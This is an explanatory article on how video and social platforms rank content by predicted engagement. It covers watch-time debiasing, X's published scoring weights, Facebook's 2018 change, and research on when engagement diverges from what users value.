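Ranking by watch time can put a poor documentary above a good short clip, and ranking by completion rate can put a poor clip above a good documentary. Both measures separate good videos from poor ones of the same length, but they fail when the lengths differ.

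Watch time also doesn't account for what a person could have watched instead. Someone who spends a minute on the poor documentary could have watched three good clips. A model that predicts only seconds per impression leaves out what the person does next, which a platform would have to count if it wanted the most viewing per session, as YouTube claimed to do in 2012.

Zhan and colleagues found duration bias in Kuaishou's records. In a sample of more than 20 billion views, watch time rose with video length. Over 11 months, the platform's impressions shifted progressively towards longer videos, which they attribute to the platform's goal of raising watch time. They also warn that a feedback loop could amplify the shift.

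The shift has other possible causes, such as creators uploading longer videos or viewers wanting them. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, claimed in an interview published in September 2026 that YouTube recommends longer videos because people increasingly watch on television and want longer videos there. He compared the belief that YouTube pushes long videos to thinking that puddles cause rain. PPC Land noted that the interview offered no data on this, and that nobody outside the company can separate the effect of viewers' demand from that of YouTube's product decisions. Kuaishou's chart doesn't establish the cause of the shift there either, because it shows only that the mix of impressions changed.

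### Comparing videos of similar length

Zhan and colleagues developed a correction called D2Q, which compares each view with other views of videos of about the same length. They argue that length affects the system in two ways. People spend longer on longer videos, and a good prediction should reflect this. But length also affects which videos the platform shows and how strongly each view influences the model during training, and they want to remove this second effect.

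One way to adjust watch time for video length is to sort the training views by the length of the video, divide them into equal groups, and replace each watch time with its percentile within its group. Suppose that 18 seconds is longer than 80% of views in a group of short clips, and that 60 seconds is longer than only 25% of views in a group of documentaries. The model then trains on 0.80 for the clip and 0.25 for the documentary. A single model can learn from all the groups because every label lies between 0 and 1.

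When a person opens the app, the model predicts a percentile for each candidate video, and the system converts it back into seconds:

predicted watch time = Φₖ⁻¹(h(u, v))

*h*(*u*, *v*) is the percentile that the model predicts for person *u* and video *v*. Φₖ⁻¹ gives the watch time at that percentile in length group *k*. In the example, 0.80 becomes 18 seconds again and 0.25 becomes 60 seconds.

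Kuaishou then ranked by these seconds, so the poor documentary would still rank above the good clip. D2Q makes predictions more accurate by keeping long videos from dominating the training, but long videos keep the advantage of their length. A platform that considered this advantage unfair would have to rank by the percentile instead of the seconds.

The researchers tested D2Q on about 1.35 billion views by 47 million people. They measured how often a model put two views in the right order of watch time, where random guessing would score 50%. A model trained directly on watch time got 68.4% of pairs right, and D2Q with 30 length groups got 71.5%. Most of this gain came from using percentiles, which raised the figure to 70.8% even with all videos in one group, although the average error in predicted watch time got worse until the researchers split the data by length. With 100 groups, the figure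 fell to 71.2% because each group held too few views.

The researchers also ran a 24-hour live test, giving each method to 5% of Kuaishou's users, or more than 15 million people. A refined version of D2Q raised total watch time by 0.75% compared with the direct model, while the adapted YouTube method raised it by 0.18%. D2Q's gain was large by the researchers' account, which puts a typical improvement to Kuaishou's system at about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly under D2Q. A day is too short to show whether people were more satisfied, and watch time was both the target and the main measure of success.

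### Comparing a view with the same person and the same video

Video length is only one reason some views last longer than others. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) also point to the video's popularity and the viewer's habits. Their method, developed at ByteDance, makes two comparisons for each view.

One comparison ranks a view against everyone else's views of the same video. If someone watched a clip for 18 seconds and 80% of its other viewers stayed for less, the view gets a percentile of 0.80. The length, creator and topic are the same for all these viewers, so they can't affect the result. The other comparison ranks the view against the same person's views of other videos. A person who lets almost everything play to the end must stay unusually long to get a high percentile. Because a person's views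 cover videos of many lengths, the researchers first group the views by video length, for example into four bands.

The two percentiles then have to become one score. The method converts each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean on a bell curve. With equal weights, it adds the two z-scores, divides by √2 and converts the result back into a percentile. A percentile of 0.80 corresponds to a z-score of 0.84, so two percentiles of 0.80 combine to

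(0.84 + 0.84) / √2 = 1.19

which is a percentile of about 0.88. The combined score is higher than either part because the method treats two signs of interest as stronger evidence than one. Percentiles of 0.80 and 0.20 would cancel out and give 0.50.

On a public dataset of 1.4 million views from Kuaishou, the combined method ordered 71.8% of pairs correctly with the simplest of four types of neural network, compared with 71.0% for the best competing method, 68.9% for D2Q and 56.8% for completion rate. These tests treat the order of actual watch times as the correct answer, which puts any measure that departs from raw watch time at a disadvantage, even if it is closer to what people like. The tests show that the method predicts watch time well, but not whether it has isolated "genuine" preference, as the researchers hope.

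ByteDance also tried the method on a live short-video platform, where the models' predicted percentiles helped to rank videos. Compared with the production model, the combined version raised watch time by 0.32%, finished videos by 1.1% and the number of days people used the app by 0.03%, and it reduced the skip rate by 0.86%. The published results don't include margins of error, and they can't be compared with D2Q's 0.75% because the platforms and baseline models were different.

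Comparing a view only with other views of the same video gives every video an average of 0.5, because its viewers spread evenly from the lowest percentile to the highest. An excellent video that nearly everyone watches for a long time gets the same average as a dull one. Liu and colleagues describe this as removing bias, but it also removes any quality that all viewers agree on. The score then measures only how much more one person likes a video than its other viewers do. Comparing the view with the person's own viewing keeps some of the lost information, which is a good reason to combine the two comparisons.

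Another line of work addresses the limit that a video's length puts on recorded watch time. A fan who would have watched a comedian for two minutes logs only 20 seconds on a 20-second clip, the same as someone who was just interested enough to finish it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 method that estimates "counterfactual watch time", or how long the person would have kept watching if the video had been long enough. The log never contains this number for a finished video, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

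### What the same number of minutes can mean

If four people each spend 20 minutes on a video, the platform logs 1,200 seconds for each of them, even if their reasons for watching differ. One might be following a repair tutorial, while another has left a concert playing as she cooks. The third might be in bed, still watching out of habit an hour after she meant to stop. The fourth might be waiting for a surprise promised in the title that never comes.

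Minutes watched are a poor measure of how much a recommendation improved on the alternatives, even when the person enjoyed every minute. Someone who plays music while cooking may be very glad of it but might have been just as happy with a hundred other recordings, whereas someone repairing a tap may need one particular tutorial.

Correcting for video length does little here, because the four videos could be equally long. Comparing a view with the person's usual behaviour helps in some cases. If someone leaves every video running while doing housework, all her views are long and none stands out. But if she does this only with concerts, they will look like her strongest interest. The third viewer's behaviour is even harder to interpret, because habitually watching one type of video late at night produces the same record as loving it.

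Short views are also ambiguous. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) compares videos that people reported as unwanted with other videos on the same platform. In both groups, the most common share of a video watched was close to zero, and 21% of all views had no watch time. Because people also often skip videos that nobody objects to, a platform can't identify unwanted videos from skips alone.

Watch time also depends on the device. Beaupré remarked that television viewers don't want to pick up the remote every five or ten minutes to choose another video. If so, part of the time they spend on a long video reflects the effort of changing it. The same person might have left the same video much earlier on a phone, where moving on takes one swipe. A model that takes the device as an input can predict both watch times correctly, but its predictions don't show which one is closer to the person's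 real interest.

YouTube has acknowledged these limits. In his later post, Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and described staying up late with random videos when he could have been learning a language. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Beaupré said in 2026 that YouTube doesn't want to assume all time is valuable, and gave the example of a viewer waiting for a payoff that never comes. The company now also estimates "valued watchtime", the minutes that people rate highly when asked. YouTube doesn't say in these statements how much weight watch time still has in the ranking, and Beaupré said the weight has no fixed value because it differs between people and devices and changes over time for each person.

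## How are many predicted actions combined into one score?

Watch time is ambiguous, but other actions can help show what a video is worth to someone. A person following a repair tutorial is more likely to save the video or send it to a friend than a person playing a concert in the background. Large platforms therefore predict many actions for each item and combine the predictions. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that no single prediction perfectly gauges whether a post is valuable to someone. Meta therefore uses a wide variety of predictions, including predictions of how people would answer surveys.

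### One network with several outputs

A platform could train a separate model for each action, but it would have to run every model on every candidate. Shares are also much rarer than clicks, and a model trained only on shares couldn't use what millions of clicks show about which topics a person follows. Engineers therefore usually train one network with several outputs, an approach called multitask learning.

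*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes a network of this kind that ranked the videos YouTube suggests after the current one. The network predicted engagement outcomes, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction outcomes, such as likes and shares. A like is still recorded behaviour, so the satisfaction outcomes are also proxies, though perhaps better ones.

The simplest multitask network passes all its data about the person and the video through shared layers, then splits into a small branch for each outcome. Sharing layers can harm learning when the outcomes are only weakly related. For example, a shocking thumbnail may raise the chance of a click and lower the chance of a like, but both predictions use the same shared layers.

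YouTube's engineers put a set of small networks called experts between the shared layers and the branches. Each outcome has its own gate, which decides how much to take from each expert:

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ gₖᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the shared layers' output for the person and the video, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and gₖᵢ(x) is the weight given to that expert's output when predicting outcome *k*. For each outcome, the weights add up to one across the experts.

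Suppose three experts output 2, 1 and −1 for a video, though real experts output long lists of numbers. If the gate for clicks gives the experts shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the mixture for clicks is 1.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If the gate for likes gives them shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the mixture for likes is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1. A final branch for each outcome turns its mixture into a prediction, so the same video can get a high predicted chance of a click and a low predicted chance of a like. Training sets the experts and the gates together, and the engineers don't assign subjects to the experts.

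In training, the gates used only a few experts about 20% of the time. The engineers fixed this by setting each expert's share to zero with a probability of 10% during training and scaling up the others, which made the gates spread their use across more experts. The experts and gates performed better than the simple shared design with the same number of parameters. Another part of the network corrects for an item's position on the page, which is discussed later with feedback loops.

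### Adding up the predictions

The network's output is a list of probabilities, but a feed needs a single order. A common solution is a weighted sum:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

The scoring weight wᵢ sets how much action *i* counts. As an example with invented figures and weights, suppose a platform predicts only likes and replies and has two posts to rank.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 | Score if a reply counts as 5 |
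|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 5% | 1% | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Question about parking rules | 2% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 | 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 |

The posts, the person and the predictions are the same in both versions, and a like always counts as 1. Raising the weight of a reply from 1 to 5 moves the question above the photo. The order flips once a reply counts for more than 1.5 likes.

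Choosing the weights therefore means choosing the target. If a platform counts a like as one point and a reply as five, the weighted sum is the average number of points it can expect from showing a post once, so ranking by the sum maximises expected points. This holds even if people who like a post are also more likely to reply, because the expected points from likes and replies can be added whether or not the two are related. The platform could train a model to predict points directly, but it would have to retrain the model after every change to the weights. With separate predictions, engineers can change the target just by adjusting a weight.

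Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. A term has little effect on the order if its prediction barely varies across candidates. If every candidate had a 2% chance of a like, raising the weight on likes from 1 to 1,000 would not change the order.

This kind of sum gives every instance of an action the same weight. A furious reply and a grateful one both count for five points unless the platform predicts them as separate actions.

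### X's published weights

X has alternated between publishing its weights and withholding them. Twitter, as X was then called, included them when it released its code in 2023. PPC Land reported that the January 2026 release left them out, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* reported the same of the May 2026 release. Machine Learning At Scale found a sum of 22 weighted actions in the May code, although some observers had assumed that the new transformer made such weights unnecessary. X published the working values on 13 August 2026. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop people from evading them.

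Antipov lists most of the August weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code, gives the weight for viewing time.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the usual way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
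| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Press accounts disagree on some figures. For example, Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives 8 for a follow, while Antipov gives 4.

Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that one particular viewer will take the action, and it doesn't count the likes or reports that a post already has. X puts the average chance of a report at less than a thousandth of the average chance of a like. At that rate, predicted reports take away less than half of what predicted likes add:

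234 × 1/1,000 = 0.234, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The large weight matters for unusual posts. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that someone will report a post, the score drops by 0.234, and a 47% chance of a like is only just enough to offset that.

Frequency also explains part of the order of the weights for positive actions. Few people copy a link, so that prediction needs a large weight to have any effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests that effort matters too, since a like takes only one tap. Because a weight reflects both an action's rarity and its importance, a high weight alone doesn't show how much X values the action.

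Viewing time can add more to a score than a like, even though its weight is only 0.004 per second, so the weights alone can be misleading. Suppose the model predicts that someone will look at a post for 10 seconds and has a 2% chance of liking it. The viewing time adds 0.04 to the score and the like adds 0.01. These predictions are invented, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the way the model scales its outputs also affects what each term contributes. Still, nearly every post gets some viewing time, and few get a like or a copied link from any given viewer.

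X also predicts whether a person will linger on a post at all, but gave this prediction a weight of zero in August.

### How the formula differs from 2023

A like had the same weight in 2023 as in August 2026, but a reply had a much larger weight in 2023. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) lists the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and about −369 for a report.

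*Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the 2023 formula, gives the example of a post with a 20% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a reply that the author engages with. The like adds 0.10 to the score, the reply 0.675 and the author's engagement 0.75, so the last two together add about 14 times as much as the like. With the August 2026 weights, the like still adds 0.10, but the reply adds only 0.25. Antipov's list has no separate weight for an author's engagement with a reply.

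When two people follow each other, X now raises the weight on a predicted reply to their original posts from 5 to 20. A post with a 10% chance of a reply then gains 2 points from this term instead of 0.5, and one with a 1% chance gains 0.2 instead of 0.05. The change therefore favours mutual followers whom the person is likely to answer, and does little for those whose posts the person reads without replying.

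The rules that X applies after the sum also change the effect of the weights. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps such posts in order but below every other post. Without this step, the later multipliers would have the opposite effect on these posts. For example, multiplying a score of −2 by 0.75, the factor for accounts a person doesn't follow, would raise it to −1.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the same factor applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so only their original posts are exempt.

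### Changes since August

Platforms often change their weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the file of weights in the 2023 release had already changed once. The August 2026 values have also changed. The fullest record of later values is in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. By his account, the weight for "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 by early December.

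The first two of these steps are increases of exactly 10%, and the last is an increase of 5%. Such round percentages look more like manual adjustments by engineers than a computed optimum.

The latest step, which Mick presents as a larger penalty for "not interested," increased that penalty relative to the weight for sending a post by direct message, which stayed at 5. But the weight for a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86 times the like weight in August to 79 times in December. Whether X has become stricter about unwanted posts depends on which action the penalty is compared with.

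Another change concerns posts that ask for engagement. Publishing a weight of 20 for copied links gives authors a reason to ask readers to copy the link, and X's code refers to a check for "copy link bait". X also labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies don't count when it ranks a post with that label. Mick found that X now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but the last switch is missing from the public code, so he couldn't confirm that the rule is active. The May code already had a simpler defence. It gave no credit for video views unless the video exceeded a minimum length, so authors couldn't collect that credit by attaching a two-second clip to a text post.

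The ranking model that Musk announced in October is meant to predict viewing time better, which could reorder feeds even if viewing time keeps the same weight. IBTimes UK notes that Musk didn't say X was removing any existing signals, and that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can. The current weights are largely public, but not the influence of this model or of the new retrieval model for posts read to the end.

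### How platforms choose the weights

The network can learn the chance of a reply because the log records who replied. The log doesn't record the total value of an impression, so someone has to choose the weights, such as how many likes a reply is worth. Platforms usually compare these choices in A/B tests.

Suppose engineers want to raise the weight of a reply from 5 to 8. They use the new formula for 1% of users for two weeks and compare them with another 1% on the old one. In this invented example, replies go up by 3%, time spent goes down by 1%, and the number of days on which people open the app stays the same. The company would launch the change if its goal were more conversation, but not if its goal were more time spent.

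The formula ranks posts by predicted actions, but the company keeps whichever formula does best on a second proxy, such as time spent, daily users or revenue. If that metric is a poor guide to whether people are well served, adding more predicted actions won't help much, because the company will tune their weights towards the same metric. For example, a platform might predict that people will regret a post but give that prediction a tiny weight because larger weights reduced time spent. Musk announced the October models with a chart of "user active seconds", a measure of time on X that he said was reaching new highs almost every day. IBTimes UK cautions that nobody has verified the figures. If X judges its changes by this measure, it is ultimately choosing the weights on replies and reports to increase time spent.

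Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible weight combinations, since 20 weights with five possible values each give about 95 trillion. Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality terms showed that short tests can also mislead.

An A/B test that divides viewers at random also misses most of authors' response to a new scoring formula. A newspaper has little reason to write differently when only 1% of its readers have the new formula. It may change all its posts once everyone has it, but by then no group of viewers is left for comparison.

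### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook's best-known change to its weights shows how much authors' responses can matter. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable.

Hagey and Horwitz described the point system behind this goal in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, using leaked documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points for how closely the poster and the person responding were connected. Facebook had chosen comments as a sign of conversation among friends, but people also comment on posts that make them angry, and both kinds of comment earned the same points.

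Facebook's own researchers reported unhealthy side effects on political and news content. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it brought more comments and reactions. Staff of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and they blamed the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was doing best.

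Most of this evidence consists of correlations and what Facebook was told by parties and publishers, who had an interest in blaming the ranking for their own choices. Politics was also growing more hostile for other reasons. The documents are good evidence that the weights rewarded divisive posts, but they don't show how much of the shift the weights caused.

Facebook later reduced several of the weights, including those for emoji reactions, which Merrill and Oremus traced in the Washington Post in 2021. In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to four. In 2020 it cut every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero. According to the documents, people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. This is stronger evidence than the complaints because the effects followed a change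 to a single weight. It also suggests that the angry reaction's weight had been lowering quality without increasing activity.

In the spring of 2020, Facebook also stopped giving extra credit to civic and health posts that it expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff proposed doing the same for other subjects, but an internal account of their meeting with Zuckerberg said the company would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the score Facebook had introduced to improve the feed and now used to decide which improvements to accept.

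In response to the reports, Facebook said that the change's name stated its purpose, and that the change had prioritised posts that lead to conversations between family and friends. It argued that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook created the divisions, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by Facebook's own researchers that the weights gave publishers and political parties a reason to post more divisive material.

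## When does engagement differ from what people value?

Facebook's experience with comments shows that engagement can mislead, but platforms also have good reasons to trust it.

### The case for engagement

Watching something takes time that people could spend on something else. Someone who watches a woodworking channel for an hour every evening therefore gives better evidence of interest than someone who ticks "woodworking" on a form, which takes almost no effort. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over answers for similar reasons. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, mention two of them: what people say may not predict what they do, and people may adjust their answers to what they think the researcher wants.

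Behaviour should also be harder to fake on a large scale than survey answers. Someone would have to produce millions of hours of plausible viewing to distort the watch-time records of a platform with a billion users, while a few hundred coordinated answers could swing a small survey. But platforms still have to deal with automated accounts, and creators can use misleading titles to get clicks from real people without faking any behaviour.

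Asking people what they value also has problems. Nobody will rate every post they see, and people who rate many in a row get tired and careless. Some have no settled preference to report. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed young adults about their news feeds for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, and one participant pointed out that a person might feel liberal on some days and something else on others.

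Critics have also blamed algorithms for choices people made deliberately. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through their own subscriptions or links on other sites. Many had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to those channels step by step.

All these arguments assume that people's choices reflect what they want. Economists and psychologists have long studied cases where this assumption fails, and choices on platforms may be one of them.

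### Impulse and judgment in the same viewer

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Like the host, the platform in their model wants to make people happy, but it can observe only how long users stay.

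In the model, a person views a stream of items one at a time. Impulse and considered judgment, which the researchers call system 1 and system 2, can each keep the person watching. Only judgment's preferences count as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe the feed and the person:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v̄ | Average value of an item while the person is still interested |
| W | What the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere |
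| q | Chance, after each item, that the person still has a considered interest in more (the "span") |
| p | Chance that an item triggers an impulse to see the next one (the "moreishness") |

Impulse acts faster than judgment. If an item triggers an impulse, the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the person uses judgment to decide whether to stay.

A session then has two phases. The person's considered interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of these brings a net benefit of v̄ − *W*. After that the person would like to leave, but impulse holds them for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These have no value to the person and each costs *W* in lost time. Adding the phases gives

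expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The person also uses judgment to decide whether to open the app. They can foresee how a visit is likely to go, and stay away if the expected net benefit is negative.

Suppose an item is worth 2 to an interested person, and the time it takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. The feeds below differ only in *q* and *p*.

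| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

If either of the next two feeds replaces the original, the person views 8 items instead of 5. Both changes look equally successful in an A/B test that measures average session length, although one raises the person's benefit by 3 and the other lowers it by 3.

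If the platform keeps making the feed harder to stop, viewing rises until the person gains nothing from a visit, and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts. The sudden exit happens only if the person correctly predicts how much they will gain from a visit. Someone who always expects to stop after five items would keep coming back and could end up worse off than if they had never opened the app.

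A livelier style can make items both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that each item in the original feed is worth 2 + 0.8*p* instead of 2, so that its value rises with moreishness. The person's net benefit is then highest at *p* = 0.5, where they view 6 items and gain 6. Viewing time keeps growing up to about *p* = 0.9, where they view between 13 and 14 items and gain nothing. In this example, a platform that raised engagement would also help its users up to *p* = 0.5.

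People can spend more time on something that benefits them less, even when they aren't acting on impulse. Suppose someone wants to learn to fix a tap. A drawn-out series holds their interest for ten videos worth 1.2 each, for a net benefit of 2. A concise series takes two videos worth 3 each, for a net benefit of 4. The person watches five times as much of the worse series because it takes longer to teach them what they wanted to learn. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the feed that maximises viewing differs from the feed that is best for the person, it has either higher moreishness or both a longer span and a lower value per item.

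### When time spent is still a good guide

It follows that a platform can safely maximise viewing if none of its content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on what the person can lose in this case:

loss ≤ 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Here α is the highest moreishness of any feed the platform could offer, β is the largest gap between any feed's average value and a typical value v₀, and *T* is the number of items the person views in the feed that is best for them. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and *T* = 5, the loss is at most 0.73, compared with a best possible benefit of about 5. The researchers compare such content to salad, which a host can keep refilling without much worry.

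A platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether people value what they view or just find it hard to stop, but it can ask them. Suppose *p* is the chance that someone views another item after wanting to stop. When *p* = 0.75, people who want to view about 5 items per visit view 8. The difference of 3 equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so a platform could estimate *p* by surveying people about how much they want to watch. Minimising unwanted viewing would be the wrong goal, because someone who never opens the app has none.

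The right design also depends on the content. Suppose the platform replaces every tenth item with a break reminder that has no value, triggers no impulse and leaves the person's interest intact. In the feed with *p* = 0.75, sessions shorten from 8 items to 7.6, and the net benefit rises from 2 to about 2.4. In the original feed, which has no moreishness, the same reminders reduce the net benefit from 5 to about 4.4.

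For simplicity, the model assumes that items don't depend on each other and that, unlike in models of addiction, past viewing doesn't change what a person enjoys. It also treats a person's considered judgment as their true preference. That seems right for someone who keeps watching clips when they want to sleep, but less so for someone who enjoys silly videos and is only embarrassed to admit it.

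### When creators compete for engagement

In that model the platform chooses among content that already exists. Creators also adapt what they make to whatever the platform rewards, which is how Goodhart's law becomes adversarial. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between creators who can put effort into quality, into tricks such as clickbait, or into both. One version, with Twitter in mind, uses these formulas:

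engagement = quality + tricks

viewer's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but viewers like quality and dislike tricks. A viewer's tolerance for tricks is *t*, and α, which has a different meaning here, is the benefit of a post with neither quality nor tricks. Because γ is below 1, tricks take less effort to make than quality.

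In a model by Immorlica and colleagues, at least two creators each make one post. The platform shows a viewer the post with the most engagement, excluding any that would leave that viewer worse off. The creator of that post gets a payoff of 1, and each creator's effort reduces their own payoff whether or not their post is shown. In equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone, creators choose partly at random, so their posts vary.

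Posts with more tricks then also tend to have higher quality. With *t* = 1 and α = 1, a viewer will accept one unit of tricks in a post of no quality, but will accept three units only if the post also has two units of quality. Creators who want to add more tricks must therefore also improve the post. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all viewers have the same tolerance and tricks take effort or money to add. This result would explain why a carefully researched video can still have a lurid thumbnail.

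Viewers may gain nothing from this competition. Suppose tricks are free and α = 1. If the platform picks posts at random, creators have no reason to put in effort, and viewers get the basic benefit of 1. If it ranks by engagement, creators add tricks until the viewer's benefit falls to zero. When viewers are identical, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random selection whenever α is positive. When α is zero or negative, viewers get nothing under either method.

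Making tricks more expensive can lower the quality of what people see. When *t* = 1 and α = 0, a creator must match each unit of tricks with a unit of quality to keep the viewer. The creator can earn at most 1, so won't spend more than that. If tricks are free, the creator can afford one unit of quality and one of tricks. If a unit of tricks costs half as much as a unit of quality, the creator can afford only two-thirds of a unit of each.

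Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing a ranking formula could therefore raise quality, because creators would waste less effort learning how to game it. That would support X's decision to publish its weights. When viewers are identical and tricks take no effort, the average quality of what people view is as high as it would be if the platform ranked by quality directly.

That result doesn't guarantee that viewers benefit. In the example with α = 0, their benefit is zero whatever tricks cost, because the tricks cancel out the quality. If the platform ranked by quality, creators would have no reason to use tricks, and viewers would keep the benefit. The result also depends on viewers being alike. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with *N* groups of viewers with very different tolerance, in which the average quality viewed is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking and 2/3 under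 quality ranking, even with free tricks.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality when groups of viewers differ enough in their tolerance. Each creator then has to aim at one group, and has less reason to put in effort for a smaller audience.

Other results favour engagement ranking. When viewers are identical, it produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. In a watch-time version of the model with two types of viewer, Immorlica and colleagues found examples where engagement ranking left viewers better off than random selection when the types were fairly similar, and worse off when they were very different.

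The comparison with quality ranking is idealised, since no platform can observe quality directly. But the model may overrate engagement ranking, because viewers in the model know how much they will like a post before they open it and can refuse a bad one. Clickbait works by hiding this information. If viewers found out only after clicking, creators could push viewers' benefit below zero.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

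Both models show how engagement could differ from what people value, but measuring the difference requires data from real feeds. A correlation between angry posts and high engagement isn't enough, because people may have chosen to follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of that choice.

The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for paid studies, between 11 and 27 February 2023. Participants were adults in the United States who used Chrome, visited Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They could take part once in each of four waves.

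Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their personalised timeline and covered the page so that they couldn't read it yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This gave them two timelines for each person, one ranked by predicted engagement and one in reverse chronological order, both without advertisements.

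Each participant then rated the tweets, which appeared in random order and mostly mixed together. For every tweet, participants reported how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they use Twitter. For tweets they considered political, they also reported the tweet's political leaning, its hostility towards their political opponents, and how it changed their view of each side.

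The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline's scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
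| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All these differences remain statistically significant after a correction for the 26 outcomes the researchers tested. Authors in the engagement timeline also expressed more sadness (by 0.22) and anxiety (by 0.23). The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings keep people coming back. Readers felt slightly happier, by 0.12, but also felt more of all three negative emotions.

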